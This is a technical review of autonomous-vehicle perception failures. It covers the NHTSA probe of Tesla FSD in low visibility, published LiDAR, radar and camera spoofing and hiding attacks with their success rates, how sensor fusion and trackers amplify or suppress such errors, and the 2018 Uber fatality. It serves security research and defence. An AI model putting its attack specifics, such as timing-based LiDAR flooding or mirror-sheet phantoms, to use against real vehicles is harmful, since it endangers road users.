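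The nine crashes do not give a crash rate either, because that would require the distance driven with FSD in poor visibility. The count may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

### Tesla's response

Tesla began developing an update to its degradation detection on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. Tesla had said in April 2025 that a technique it calls "direct photon counting" eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. Finer brightness measurements can help with glare as long as the pixels are not saturated, but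 they cannot recover light that dust has blocked.

Tesla's full defence is not public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first reply secret permanently, arguing that competitors could learn how FSD works, particularly in reduced visibility. A reply from summer 2025 is entirely confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* reports that Tesla has also settled a lawsuit over the Arizona death, and that the company says it changed the cameras on older vehicles and is working with regulators.

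Radar is a central point of dispute. Tesla began removing it in mid-2021, and Elon Musk argued that the cameras had become so good that radar only made the combined signal noisier. Jalopnik counters that glare, fog and dust have little effect on radar. NHTSA has requested all material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of camera-only sensing. The title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but the contents are not public. It is also uncertain whether radar would have prevented the fatal crash, because many driver-assistance systems ignore weak radar echoes from stationary objects to avoid braking for signs and bridges.

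The move to cameras also coincided with complaints of the opposite error, sudden braking with nothing ahead. Drivers reported it on fast, sunny roads with shadows across them. Reported incidents fell from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025 and three in the first part of 2026, according to The Brake Report's *NHTSA Closes Tesla Phantom Braking Probe* (2026). Most drivers pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and no car came to a complete stop. NHTSA closed its investigation of the braking, which covered 695,000 vehicles, on 2 July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard (Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026)).

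On the same day, NHTSA sent Tesla its questions about poor visibility, including whether changes that reduced needless braking also altered the number of real objects the system missed. A developer can reduce braking for phantom objects by requiring more evidence before the car brakes, but the system may then miss a real car in glare, because the evidence for it is also weak. It is not known whether Tesla made this tradeoff.

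Tesla had until 12 August to answer most of the questions and until 23 September for eight of them, including those about needless braking and the radar document, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a Tesla struck a parked patrol car in California on 13 October, mentions the analysis but reports no outcome. The driver said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that it was active, and nothing yet links the crash to poor visibility. As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have closed EA26002 or announced a resulting recall.

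## Physical interference with sensors, and what sensor fusion stops

Fog and dirt degrade sensor data, and an attacker can do so deliberately by sending false signals to a sensor or placing an object that distorts its measurements. Neither attack requires access to the vehicle's data. But the attacker has to cope with distance, aim and weather, and most automated vehicles have other sensors that keep working.

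### How false laser returns add or hide points

A basic LiDAR cannot distinguish its own echo from someone else's laser pulse of the same wavelength. If a false pulse replaces the echo and arrives earlier or later by Δt, the measured distance is wrong by

Δd = c Δt / 2

where c is the speed of light. An error of 10 billionths of a second therefore moves a point 1.5 m along the beam.

To create a phantom car, the attacker has to know when the LiDAR will fire in each direction and time the false pulses so that the resulting points outline a car. Hiding a real car can be easier. Shifting the car's points elsewhere also takes precise timing, but flooding the receiver with pulses does not. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) explains that flooding gives nearly every beam several false returns, so the measured distances become almost random and the car's shape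 disappears.

### From ten false points to thousands

In 2015, Petit and colleagues recorded a LiDAR's pulses and replayed them to create false points, but these could appear only farther from the LiDAR than their own device. Two years later, Shin and colleagues placed about ten false points closer to the LiDAR than their device.

Ten points are too few to outline a car, so Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, searched for a small pattern of points that the detector would mistake for an obstacle. In this white-box attack, about 60 points were enough to create a phantom obstacle a few metres ahead of a vehicle running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, needed no knowledge of the network. They used up to 200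 points in patterns taken from distant or partly hidden cars. Such cars return few points, so a detector has to accept a sparse group of points as a car. *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving*, by Capraru, Lupu and colleagues, puts the success rates at about 75% for the 2019 attack and 80% for the 2020 one.

Both attacks assumed that a laser could make a real sensor register a chosen pattern of points. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, point out that nobody had measured how well this worked, and that earlier attacks had been tested almost entirely on one older LiDAR, the Velodyne VLP-16. With better equipment, they could add more than 6,000 points, enough to form a recognisable car or person without exploiting any weakness in the detector. But of the nine LiDAR models they compared, they could produce a chosen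 pattern only on the VLP-16.

Newer LiDARs vary the timing of their pulses at random, mainly to avoid interference from other LiDARs. If an attacker's timing is off by 20 nanoseconds, a false point lands 3 m from its intended position, and a different random error for each point destroys the pattern of false points. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) lists random timing for five of six newer models and none of three older ones. Some newer models also "fingerprint" their pulses by giving them a recognisable pattern, and reject returns without it.

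Random timing does not stop flooding. In the comparison of nine LiDARs, Sato and colleagues found that flooding could remove more than 5,000 points from a 10 m × 10 m area, enough to hide five cars. Newer sensors therefore make it much harder to create a phantom object than to hide a real one, but a missed object is more likely to lead to a direct collision.

### A LiDAR attack on a moving car

In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) found no earlier physical test of LiDAR spoofing on a target moving faster than 5 km/h or more than 15 m away. They built a roadside system that automatically tracks an approaching LiDAR, and tested it on a closed private road.

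A person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof towards a pedestrian standing 2 m to the side of the lane. The attack began when the car was about 110 m from the roadside device. The team made four runs at each of six speeds, from 10 to 60 km/h, and counted how often the detector missed the pedestrian.

The first LiDAR was a newer model without fingerprinting, and its manufacturer supplied the detector. At 60 km/h, flooding hid the pedestrian in 100% of frames between 30 and 70 m, 96% between 20 and 30 m, and 85% closer than 20 m. Without the attack, the detector found the pedestrian in every frame between 10 and 40 m, so the attack caused the misses in that range. Higher speed did not make the attack less effective.

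These rates matter because the error persisted as the car approached the pedestrian. At 60 km/h, the car takes three seconds to go from 70 m to 20 m away, which is about 30 frames at ten frames per second. An error that persists this reliably qualifies for the top grade for continuity in the survey by Zhang and colleagues. The car needs about 36 m to stop from 60 km/h on dry asphalt, assuming a one-second reaction time, so it could not stop in time if the detector first reported the pedestrian at 20 m.

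The team adapted the flooding to get past the second LiDAR's fingerprinting. At 60 km/h, the adapted attack hid the pedestrian in every frame beyond 40 m, but in only 50% of frames between 20 and 30 m. The detector missed the pedestrian in about half of the frames at that distance even without an attack, so the test does not clearly show that the attack still worked there. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop to their receiver, which sometimes failed to pick up the LiDAR's light.

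They also projected a phantom wall in front of a moving car with an older LiDAR that lacked random timing. With the car travelling at 60 km/h, the wall had about 1,000 points at a distance of 20 to 30 m and about 250 at 50 to 60 m.

Driving software controlled the vehicle only in two slower tests. In one, a small vehicle running an older version of Autoware normally stopped 7 m before an inflatable car, but under attack it drove into the car at 5 km/h. In the other, it was travelling at 15 km/h when it stopped for a phantom wall, and it stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. The team has shown a long-lasting sensor error at road speed and a collision at walking pace, but not both in the same test.

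### Objects that alter a laser scan

An attacker can change what the laser hits instead of sending signals. A solid object adds points to the point cloud, and its shape determines where they are. If the object is on or near a car, these points change the features the detector calculates for the car. A smooth, reflective surface deflects the beams, so the LiDAR records nothing there.

In 2020, Tu and colleagues designed an object that, when placed on a vehicle's roof, hid the vehicle from LiDAR detection with a success rate of 80%, according to the survey *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021). In experiments in the CARLA simulator, *OBJVanish* (2025) found that varying one object's properties did not produce an attack that worked across LiDAR detectors. Combining several objects had a stronger effect on most of the detectors.

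Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible but Detected*, created phantom objects by removing LiDAR points. A real car blocks the laser and leaves a shadow behind it, an area without points. Their attack, Shadow Hack, imitated this shadow with a flat mirror sheet on the road, and the detector reported a car where there was only a gap in the points. The sheet deflected an average of 96.5% to 99.8% of the expected points, depending on which of five LiDARs they used.

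The cause is in the training data. KITTI's annotators labelled cars even when other objects hid them from the LiDAR. Of the 28,242 labelled cars, 332 have no LiDAR points, and about 10% have ten or fewer. A detector trained on KITTI can therefore learn to treat a gap of the right shape in the LiDAR points as a car.

In the physical test, Kobayashi and colleagues placed a stationary LiDAR at five distances from the sheet and recorded 50 frames at each. The table gives the percentage of frames in which each detector reported a phantom car.

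| Detector | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m | 25 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 0 | 100 | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| SECOND-IoU | 0 | 98 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

In simulation, the attack worked over a wider range, from 11 to 21 m for PointPillars and from about 8 to 23 m for SECOND-IoU, a version of SECOND. It never worked on PointRCNN, which processes raw points. Noise in the real measurements probably explains why the physical range was narrower. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels the 5 m between the two successful physical distances for PointPillars in about 0.4 seconds, so it might detect the phantom in only a few frames. Crossing the 10 m simulated range for PointPillars would take about 0.7 seconds.

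Shadow Hack also depends heavily on how the training data is labelled. It failed against versions of PointPillars trained on nuScenes and Lyft, another driving dataset, both of which label only objects that contain LiDAR points. When Kobayashi and colleagues relabelled KITTI in a similar way and retrained PointPillars, the attack became much less effective. The near-perfect rates therefore apply to detectors trained on one labelling style, and a company that trains on its own data may not have this weakness. But developers have a reason to label hidden cars, since this helps a tracker follow them while they are briefly out of view.

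### Misleading radar and cameras

Most automotive radars transmit a signal whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing frequency has risen further, and the difference between the two gives the distance:

R = c Δf / (2S)

Here Δf is the difference in frequency and S is the rate at which the frequency rises. An attacker who imitates the signal with a different Δf creates an echo at a false distance. Changing the signal in other ways can produce a false speed or direction.

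According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers have used such signals to add phantom objects, move real ones and hide them. Some attacks require knowledge of the radar's signal, while others estimate it by listening. An attacker can also use reflective tags that transmit nothing. To hide an object, the attacker needs a false signal strong enough to overwhelm the radar. The attacker has an advantage because a radar echo travels both ways and so weakens faster with distance. If the distance doubles, the echo from a small object falls to a sixteenth of its strength, but a signal sent directly to the radar falls only to a quarter.

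An attacker needs a continuous series of false signals to make an object appear to move convincingly, and precise control to fake its direction. In the survey's analysis, false radar signals that add or hide objects cause a wrong reaction only in a vehicle that relies on radar alone. Some driver-assistance functions come close to relying on radar alone, since many emergency-braking and blind-spot systems use radar as a basis.

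Strong light, lasers and infrared light can also distort camera images, and sound at the right pitch can blur them by shaking the camera's stabiliser. One attack in the survey combines sound with an image patch that has no effect until the sound blurs the image. Acoustic attacks need a nearby source that is well aligned with the sensor, and background noise weakens them.

### Aim, distance and weather

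Aiming a laser at a LiDAR becomes harder with distance, because an error of 0.1 degrees moves the beam 17 cm to the side at 100 m, which can be enough to miss the sensor. The roadside system that Sato and colleagues built tracked its target only horizontally, so it needed a flat, straight road and a known sensor height. Hills and bends would make the attack harder, although the researchers argue that vehicles usually reach high speeds on flat, straight roads.

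At close range, an attacker must add more false points to create a convincing phantom and remove more real ones to hide a car. The number of points on a car is roughly proportional to 1/R², where R is its distance from the sensor, so a car 5 m away has 16 times as many as one 20 m away. Sato and colleagues apparently had to remove at least 95% of a pedestrian's points to fool the detector completely. According to Zhang and colleagues, one group hid objects as close as 5 m from certain LiDARs by placing other objects in the scene, but the effect weakened as the hidden object came closer. Light attacks on cameras have a similar limit, because a nearby car fills more of the image.

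Rain weakens laser light and shortens the range at which an attacker can receive the LiDAR's pulses and respond to them. But it can also help the attacker, because it weakens genuine echoes, which cross the rain twice, more than false pulses, which cross it once. Capraru and colleagues report that heavy rain removed more than 90% of the points on the road surface beyond 12 m. At 13 m, the number of points on a car fell from about 100 to 50 as the rain increased from 10 to 40 mm an hour.

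When there are fewer genuine points, a phantom needs fewer false ones to look normal. Capraru and colleagues found that 10 to 20 well-placed points could make several detectors report a phantom car with high confidence. However, their evidence comes partly from simulation, and they designed the attack themselves. Placing exactly those points with a laser would also be difficult on a newer LiDAR that randomizes its timing. In Shadow Hack, raindrops on the mirror sheet scatter light back to the sensor, and wind can move the sheet.

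### Three ways to combine sensors

All the attack results so far concern detectors that use one kind of sensor. In a vehicle with several kinds, the effect of a false signal depends on the stage at which the software combines their data.

Early fusion combines camera and LiDAR data before detection. For example, software can attach colours or object labels from the camera image to the LiDAR points in the same direction. If flooding removes a car's points, the software has nowhere to attach the image information about that car, so the detector may miss it even though the camera recorded it clearly.

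Feature-level fusion uses separate networks to turn the image and the point cloud into features, then combines these in a shared network that produces the boxes. The network learns during training how much to rely on each sensor.

Late fusion runs a separate detector for each sensor and merges their object lists. The merging can follow fixed rules. Guesmi and Shafique describe these as easier to interpret and more flexible when developers replace a detector. Learned fusion often gives higher accuracy. They note that all fusion rests on the assumption that at least one sensor is usually reliable.

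### When a corrupted sensor is outvoted and when it dominates

Suppose a vehicle uses late fusion and averages the two confidence scores for each possible object:

s = w × s_LiDAR + (1 − w) × s_camera

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and the vehicle accepts an object if s is at least 0.5. The table compares equal weights with a LiDAR weight of 0.8. The last two columns use simpler rules. One requires at least one sensor's score to reach 0.5, and the other requires both to.

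| Situation | Camera | LiDAR | Equal weights | LiDAR weight 0.8 | Either sensor | Both sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real car, attack removes its LiDAR points | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55, accepted | 0.34, missed | accepted | missed |
| Phantom car made of false LiDAR points | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.48, rejected | 0.73, accepted | accepted | rejected |
| Real car, attack affects both sensors | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20, missed | 0.20, missed | missed | missed |

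With equal weights, the camera overrides the corrupted LiDAR in the first two cases. With a LiDAR weight of 0.8, both attacks succeed. Accepting an object detected by either sensor prevents the missed car but admits the phantom object, and requiring detection by both sensors has the opposite effect.

Giving the camera and LiDAR equal weight causes problems in normal driving. At night, a pedestrian in dark clothes might score 0.05 on the camera and 0.90 on the LiDAR. The phantom car has the same scores, so no rule that uses only these two scores can reject the phantom and keep the pedestrian. The vehicle needs more information, such as how well the camera is working or a radar reading.

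### What happened in tests with fusion

Researchers have rarely tested whether sensor fusion stops their attacks. Zhang and colleagues counted 59 published attacks on object detection or on a vehicle's estimate of its own position, only four of which had been tested with fusion. The other 55 may have much lower success rates in a vehicle where a second sensor's readings contradict the first's.

Kobayashi and colleagues tested the Shadow Hack attack against sensor fusion in simulation. They combined PointPillars with an image detector and accepted an object if either detector reported one. The image detector correctly reported nothing on the mirror sheet, but the system still accepted the phantom object from PointPillars. They conclude that the attack is effective against fusion, but this result follows from the rule they chose. A rule that required both detectors to report an object would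 have rejected the phantom.

Sato and colleagues are also pessimistic about fusion, partly because their laser attack worked on a vehicle running real driving software. But that vehicle detected obstacles from its LiDAR data, so the result is weak evidence about vehicles that also detect obstacles with cameras. Their argument that additional LiDARs may not help is stronger. LiDARs that scan the same area can interfere with each other, so each area probably has only one LiDAR covering it, and an attacker may need to blind only that one.

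A learned fusion model can fail even when an attacker changes only the data from the sensor the model relies on less. In *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested AVOD, which combines image and LiDAR features, on KITTI data. They paired images with LiDAR data from different scenes. AVOD still placed 91% of the boxes where the LiDAR data indicated, so it relied mainly on the LiDAR.

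Small white-box changes to the image, with the LiDAR data left unchanged, hid 94% of the 10,920 vehicles that AVOD had previously detected, and 97% of pedestrians and cyclists. The two results are consistent because an image of the wrong scene is only unhelpful, whereas the altered image contains a pattern chosen to suppress the detection. A sensor that has little influence on detections from ordinary data can therefore have a decisive influence under attack, and a fixed weight like the one in the table cannot represent this difference.

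Image changes also created phantoms in 89% of attempts, even though Park and colleagues limited AVOD to places with some LiDAR points. Creating phantoms required much larger image changes than hiding objects, with a median of over 1.3 per pixel on the researchers' scale compared with 0.28. A single patch pasted onto different vehicles hid 64% of them, while random patches hid none. All these tests were digital and used one detector, so the rates for a printed patch could be much lower.

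An attacker can also make false LiDAR data agree with the camera. The survey describes work by Hallyburton and colleagues, who changed only the LiDAR data but placed the changes where they dominated the fused result. A camera measures direction well but distance poorly, so if false points lie in the same direction as a real car but at a different distance, the image may appear to confirm them.

In 2021, Cao and colleagues used an object that disturbed the camera and the LiDAR together, so that the vehicle failed to detect it. Unlike a mirror sheet or a laser that affects only the LiDAR, the object can disturb both sensors because they measure the same surface. Its shape changes how it looks in the image and where the laser points fall, so the attacker can search for a shape that harms both detectors. This corresponds to the third row of the table in the example above, where no rule for combining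 the scores can recover the object.

Zhang and colleagues listed coordinated attacks on camera and LiDAR detection among underexplored threats. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) presents such an attack, which sends coordinated false signals to both sensors. In the same year, Cui and colleagues designed adversarial objects to work across several kinds of sensor and over successive frames. Coordinated attacks are harder to carry out because the two false measurements have to agree in position and time as the vehicle moves.

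### A fusion detector with late LiDAR data

Fusion can also introduce errors if the data from one sensor arrives late. Zhang and colleagues tested BEVFusion, a widely used detector that combines camera and LiDAR features in a bird's-eye-view map. They gave it nuScenes data in which the LiDAR was one second behind the cameras. BEVFusion misplaced some objects and missed others, including a vehicle 10 m ahead.

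The size of the mismatch helps explain this. At 50 km/h, the ego vehicle travels 14 m in a second. Without a correction for this movement, LiDAR data from one second earlier would place a stationary car 24 m ahead, while the current image would show it at 10 m.

Causing a delay requires less precision than creating a phantom, because the attacker doesn't have to place a box at a particular spot. Earlier studies of misaligned sensors typically assumed delays below half a second, but Zhang and colleagues cite attacks that slowed processing by more than eight seconds in some cases. Their own demonstration used recorded data, and they added the delay directly instead of causing it through an attack. They note that the effect varies between networks and that BEVFusion is particularly sensitive to late LiDAR data.

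## How detection errors grow or fade in tracking and prediction

A wrong box that gets past sensor fusion goes through tracking and prediction before it can affect the planner. The tracker compares the box with earlier frames, and the prediction stage extends the resulting track into the future. Tracking removes many brief errors, but because both stages estimate motion, a small error in an object's position can become a large error in where the object seems to be heading.

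### How a tracker works, frame by frame

AB3DMOT is a simple tracker that researchers often use as a baseline. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *3D Multi-Object Tracking*, built it from two classical methods: the Kalman filter, which estimates position and velocity from noisy measurements, and the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best set of pairs between two lists. In every frame, AB3DMOT goes through five steps:

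1. Predict: it moves each track to where the object should be now, assuming constant velocity.
2. Match: it compares the predicted boxes with the new detections and pairs them so that the total overlap is as large as possible. It rejects pairs that hardly overlap.
3. Update: for each pair, it takes a weighted average of the predicted and the detected box.
4. Create: a detection without a track may be a new object. Once AB3DMOT has matched it in the next three frames, it starts a track with a velocity of zero.
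5. Delete: a track without a detection may belong to an object that has left. AB3DMOT keeps moving the track forward for two frames, then deletes it.

According to *Immortal Tracker* (2021), 3D trackers usually create and delete tracks by counting frames. Waiting more frames before starting a track reduces false positives but increases misses. For cars on KITTI, AB3DMOT normally produced 365 false positives and 788 misses. When Weng and colleagues let it start a track immediately, false positives rose to 797 and misses fell to 693. When they made it wait five frames, false positives fell to 278 and misses rose to 988.

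A tracker cannot make up for a poor detector. When Weng and colleagues replaced the LiDAR detector with one that used a single camera image, false positives rose to 1,045 and misses to 1,894.

### One displaced box, and five in a row

The weights in the update step depend on how uncertain the prediction and the detection are. In one dimension, let x⁻ be the predicted position, with variance P, and let z be the detected position, with variance R. The Kalman filter computes

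K = P / (P + R)

x = x⁻ + K (z − x⁻)

and reduces the variance to (1 − K)P. If the prediction has a standard error of 0.5 m and the detection one of 1 m, K is 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2. The new estimate therefore moves a fifth of the way from the prediction to the detection.

The difference between detection and prediction also corrects the velocity:

v = v⁻ + K_v (z − x⁻)

K_v is larger when the velocity is less certain. This second correction is what turns an error in position into an error in motion.

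Suppose a car drives straight ahead in the lane next to the ego vehicle's. The lanes are 3.5 m wide and both cars are 2 m wide, which leaves 1.5 m between the cars. The detector places the car's box 1 m too close to the ego vehicle's lane. The displaced box still has an IoU of 0.33 with the predicted box, so the tracker matches them. The table uses ten frames per second, K = 0.2 and K_v = 0.2 per second, with both gains held constant for simplicity. It shows the false sideways speed and how far to the side the car would be after three seconds at that speed.

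| Frame | Speed, box displaced in frame 1 only | Position 3 s later | Speed, box displaced in every frame | Position 3 s later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 m/s | 0.80 m | 0.20 m/s | 0.80 m |
| 2 | 0.16 m/s | 0.64 m | 0.36 m/s | 1.44 m |
| 3 | 0.12 m/s | 0.51 m | 0.47 m/s | 1.95 m |
| 4 | 0.08 m/s | 0.39 m | 0.56 m/s | 2.34 m |
| 5 | 0.06 m/s | 0.28 m | 0.61 m/s | 2.62 m |

If the box is displaced in only one frame, the predicted position never crosses the 1.5 m gap, and the error fades. If the box is displaced in every frame, the predicted position crosses the gap from the third frame on. By the fifth frame, the car appears about to cut in front of the ego vehicle, although it has not moved sideways.

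With a constant displacement, the false speed peaks at 0.66 m/s in the seventh frame and then falls, because the track has caught up with the displaced boxes. The false speed would last only if the displacement kept growing. A sudden large displacement does not work either, because a box 2 m to the side would no longer overlap the predicted one, so the tracker would not match them.

Higher values of K and K_v make the tracker respond faster when a real car swerves or brakes, but also when a detection is wrong. With K = 0.4 and K_v = 1 per second, a single displaced box puts the predicted position 3.4 m to the side. The prediction then takes two correct frames to return to within the gap.

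### How many frames an attacker needs

In 2020, Apollo and Autoware both used Kalman filters for tracking. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) assumes that an attack has only limited effects on what the vehicle perceives unless it can fool the detector consistently.

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) found in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* that how consistently an attack must succeed depends on its aim. For a camera that records 30 frames per second, they used recommended settings under which the tracker creates a track after 6 frames and deletes it after 60 frames without a match. To erase a car from the tracker's output, an attacker would have to hide it for 60 frames in a row, which Jia and colleagues equate with a success rate of over 98% per frame. If the frames were independent, an attack with a 98.3% success rate per frame would hide the car in all 60 only about 36% of the time.

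They then tried an attack called tracker hijacking, which doesn't only hide the car's box but shifts it as far as possible in a chosen direction while keeping it close enough to match the track. The track acquires a false velocity and moves away from the real car. When the detector works normally again, the car no longer matches its old track, so the tracker treats it as a new object. With the recommended settings, the old track can continue as a phantom object for two seconds, and the real car has no track for 0.2 seconds.

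Jia and colleagues tested this on 20 short videos from Berkeley Deep Drive, a collection of driving recordings. Hijacking a track took two to three frames on average. One frame was enough in 30% or 50% of cases, depending on how much weight the filter gave to new detections, and three frames were enough nearly every time. Hiding the car for three frames, by contrast, succeeded in at most 25% of cases.

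All the image changes were digital, and the tracker followed 2D boxes in the image. An attempt counted as successful if the car no longer matched any existing track, so the results do not show how a vehicle would have reacted. A phantom that appears to cut in for two seconds is probably more serious than a 0.2-second gap in the track of the car ahead.

With AB3DMOT's settings, a hijacked track would disappear after two frames without a match, but an attacker could erase a real car's track by hiding the car for only a few frames. Keeping unmatched tracks longer helps the tracker retain real objects that the detector misses, but it also makes false tracks last longer.

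### From a track to a predicted path

The simplest prediction extends a track at constant velocity. If the position is wrong by e_x and the velocity by e_v, the error after t seconds is

e(t) = e_x + e_v t

Heading errors grow in the same way. If a car travelling at 50 km/h appears to point 5 degrees off its true direction, its predicted position is 3.6 m off after three seconds, about the width of a lane. AB3DMOT corrects boxes that point almost backwards, but a 5-degree error enters the weighted average uncorrected. The heading errors that Chandorkar and colleagues measured under attack therefore matter even when the box is in the right place.

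Learned predictors use more of the track's history and usually a lane map. This makes them sensitive to other tracking errors. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* that missed objects, phantom objects and identity switches, where the tracker gives the same object a different identity, can all lead to wrong forecasts.

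Complete driving software can stop some of these errors. According to Zhang and colleagues, Apollo smooths an object's path before prediction and may skip prediction if the object is barely moving. It uses its neural predictor only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings. Elsewhere, the lanes largely determine the predicted path, so a small false sideways speed may have no effect.

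These details can decide whether an attack works. Zhang and colleagues describe a physical test in which researchers placed objects around a parked car, causing the LiDAR detector to misplace the car's bounding box. The predictor then expected the parked car to move, which caused unnecessary hard braking. Apollo would not have predicted a path for a stationary car, so the same error would probably not have spread past prediction.

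It is hard to say how common such protection is. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) notes that tests of prediction need to account for detection and tracking errors, and that no realistic benchmark exists yet. A predictor's accuracy on clean tracks is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy after a detection error.

*Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes some newer predictors that forecast paths directly from sensor data instead of from a list of tracks. They cannot lose a track through a bad match, but they also have no separate tracker to filter out a brief error.

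### A graph of how errors spread

Zhang and colleagues developed the System Error Propagation Graph to compare attacks on different sensors and vehicles. Each node represents an attack, an error in one component, or a physical consequence such as a collision. Each transition leads from one or more nodes to the next and has a condition that the error must meet to continue.

The conditions refer to attributes of the error. The most important here are continuity and the distance between the error and the ego vehicle. Continuity is low if the error lasts one frame, medium if it affects several frames but not consistently, and high if it occurs reliably in every frame. These are the main rules for tracking and prediction:

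| Stage | What the error needs | What the stage can change |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Medium continuity, and an error that changes over time | Continuity can rise from medium to high |
| Prediction | High continuity, and an error that changes over time | Distance can shrink from medium to close |
| Braking or collision | A close error and a moving ego vehicle | |

The rules fit the worked example. A displacement in one frame has low continuity and fades, and a constant displacement eventually stops producing a false velocity. Tracking can raise continuity by filling gaps. If a phantom is missing from an occasional frame, the tracker keeps moving its track forward, so the predictor receives an unbroken path.

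One of the graphs shows two paths from a phantom vehicle, made of false LiDAR points, to hard braking. Both begin when the LiDAR detector reports the phantom, and both require the false LiDAR data to dominate sensor fusion. On the first path, the ego vehicle brakes for the phantom itself, so the phantom has to appear close in front of it. The attack usually fails at this step because convincing phantoms are harder to create at close range.

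On the second path, the phantom appears farther away and moves. Suppose it is 30 m ahead in the next lane, driving 10 m/s slower than the ego vehicle and drifting towards the ego vehicle's lane at 1 m/s. It poses no immediate threat, but in three seconds the ego vehicle would catch up with it, and by then the phantom would have moved 3 m sideways, almost to the middle of the ego vehicle's lane. The predictor therefore forecasts a collision, and the planner may brake hard, even though the attacker never created a phantom at close range.

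Zhang and colleagues consider the second path more feasible and believe existing equipment can produce the moving phantom it needs. That may be too optimistic for newer LiDARs, whose random pulse timing breaks up patterns of false points. The phantom must also move smoothly long enough to pass through both the tracker and the predictor. In an earlier experiment on trajectory prediction, sustaining an error over six frames was much harder than causing it in one.

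The graph has no probabilities, so it can show which conditions an attack must meet but not how often attacks would meet them. Two experts built each graph by hand and then reconciled their versions. In a pilot study, 15 security researchers each assessed the graph for a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on every aspect of correctness, but only 53% were satisfied with how the graphs represented uncertainty.

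### Two demonstrations on nuScenes recordings

Zhang and colleagues also introduced errors into a nuScenes recording to see how the errors would spread. They combined BEVFusion for detection, AB3DMOT for tracking and the learned model Trajectron++ for prediction.

The first demonstration changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" without moving its box. The tracker, AB3DMOT, handles the two classes separately, so it started a new track for the supposed motorcycle. After 0.5 seconds, it deleted the car's track, which no longer matched any detections. The new track had less than 0.5 seconds of motion data, too little for the predictor to start. The car therefore had no predicted path, even though the detector had reported an object in the right place the whole time.

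An attacker needs less precision to change a car's label than to hide the car, but the result depends on how the tracker treats labels. Apollo and Autoware make a match less likely when the labels differ, but a box in exactly the expected place might still continue the old track.

In the second demonstration, Zhang and colleagues introduced errors of less than 1 m into the ego vehicle's estimated position before detection and tracking. Driving software usually converts detections into map coordinates by adding each object's relative position to this estimate. If the estimate drifts by half a metre in half a second, a parked car appears to move at 1 m/s. With one particular error, the predictor forecast that another car would accelerate towards the ego vehicle, although detection and tracking had otherwise worked correctly.

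These demonstrations are single examples on recorded data. They show that the errors can spread in this way, but they give no success rates, and no vehicle responded to the false predictions.

### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

A fatal crash had already shown the danger of changing labels on a real road. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, hit and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the software's actions from the vehicle's recorded data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

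Uber's system generated possible paths from an object's tracking history and from a typical goal for its class. For a vehicle or a bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was generally to continue along that lane. The system assigned no goal to an unknown object and treated it as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

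The system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, while the SUV was travelling at 44 mph, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (LiDAR) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
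| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's path |

A few seconds of tracking history would have shown that the woman was walking steadily across the road, but the system discarded that history each time it reclassified her. When a classification lasted long enough for the system to estimate her motion again, it predicted that she would travel along the lane, because it assumed that vehicles and bicycles do so.

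Because of the early errors, the system recognised the danger too late for the SUV to stop. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the SUV was a little under 50 m from the point of impact and could still have stopped in about 42 m, even though the software limited braking to 7 m/s² and increased it gradually. When the system recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 m remained.

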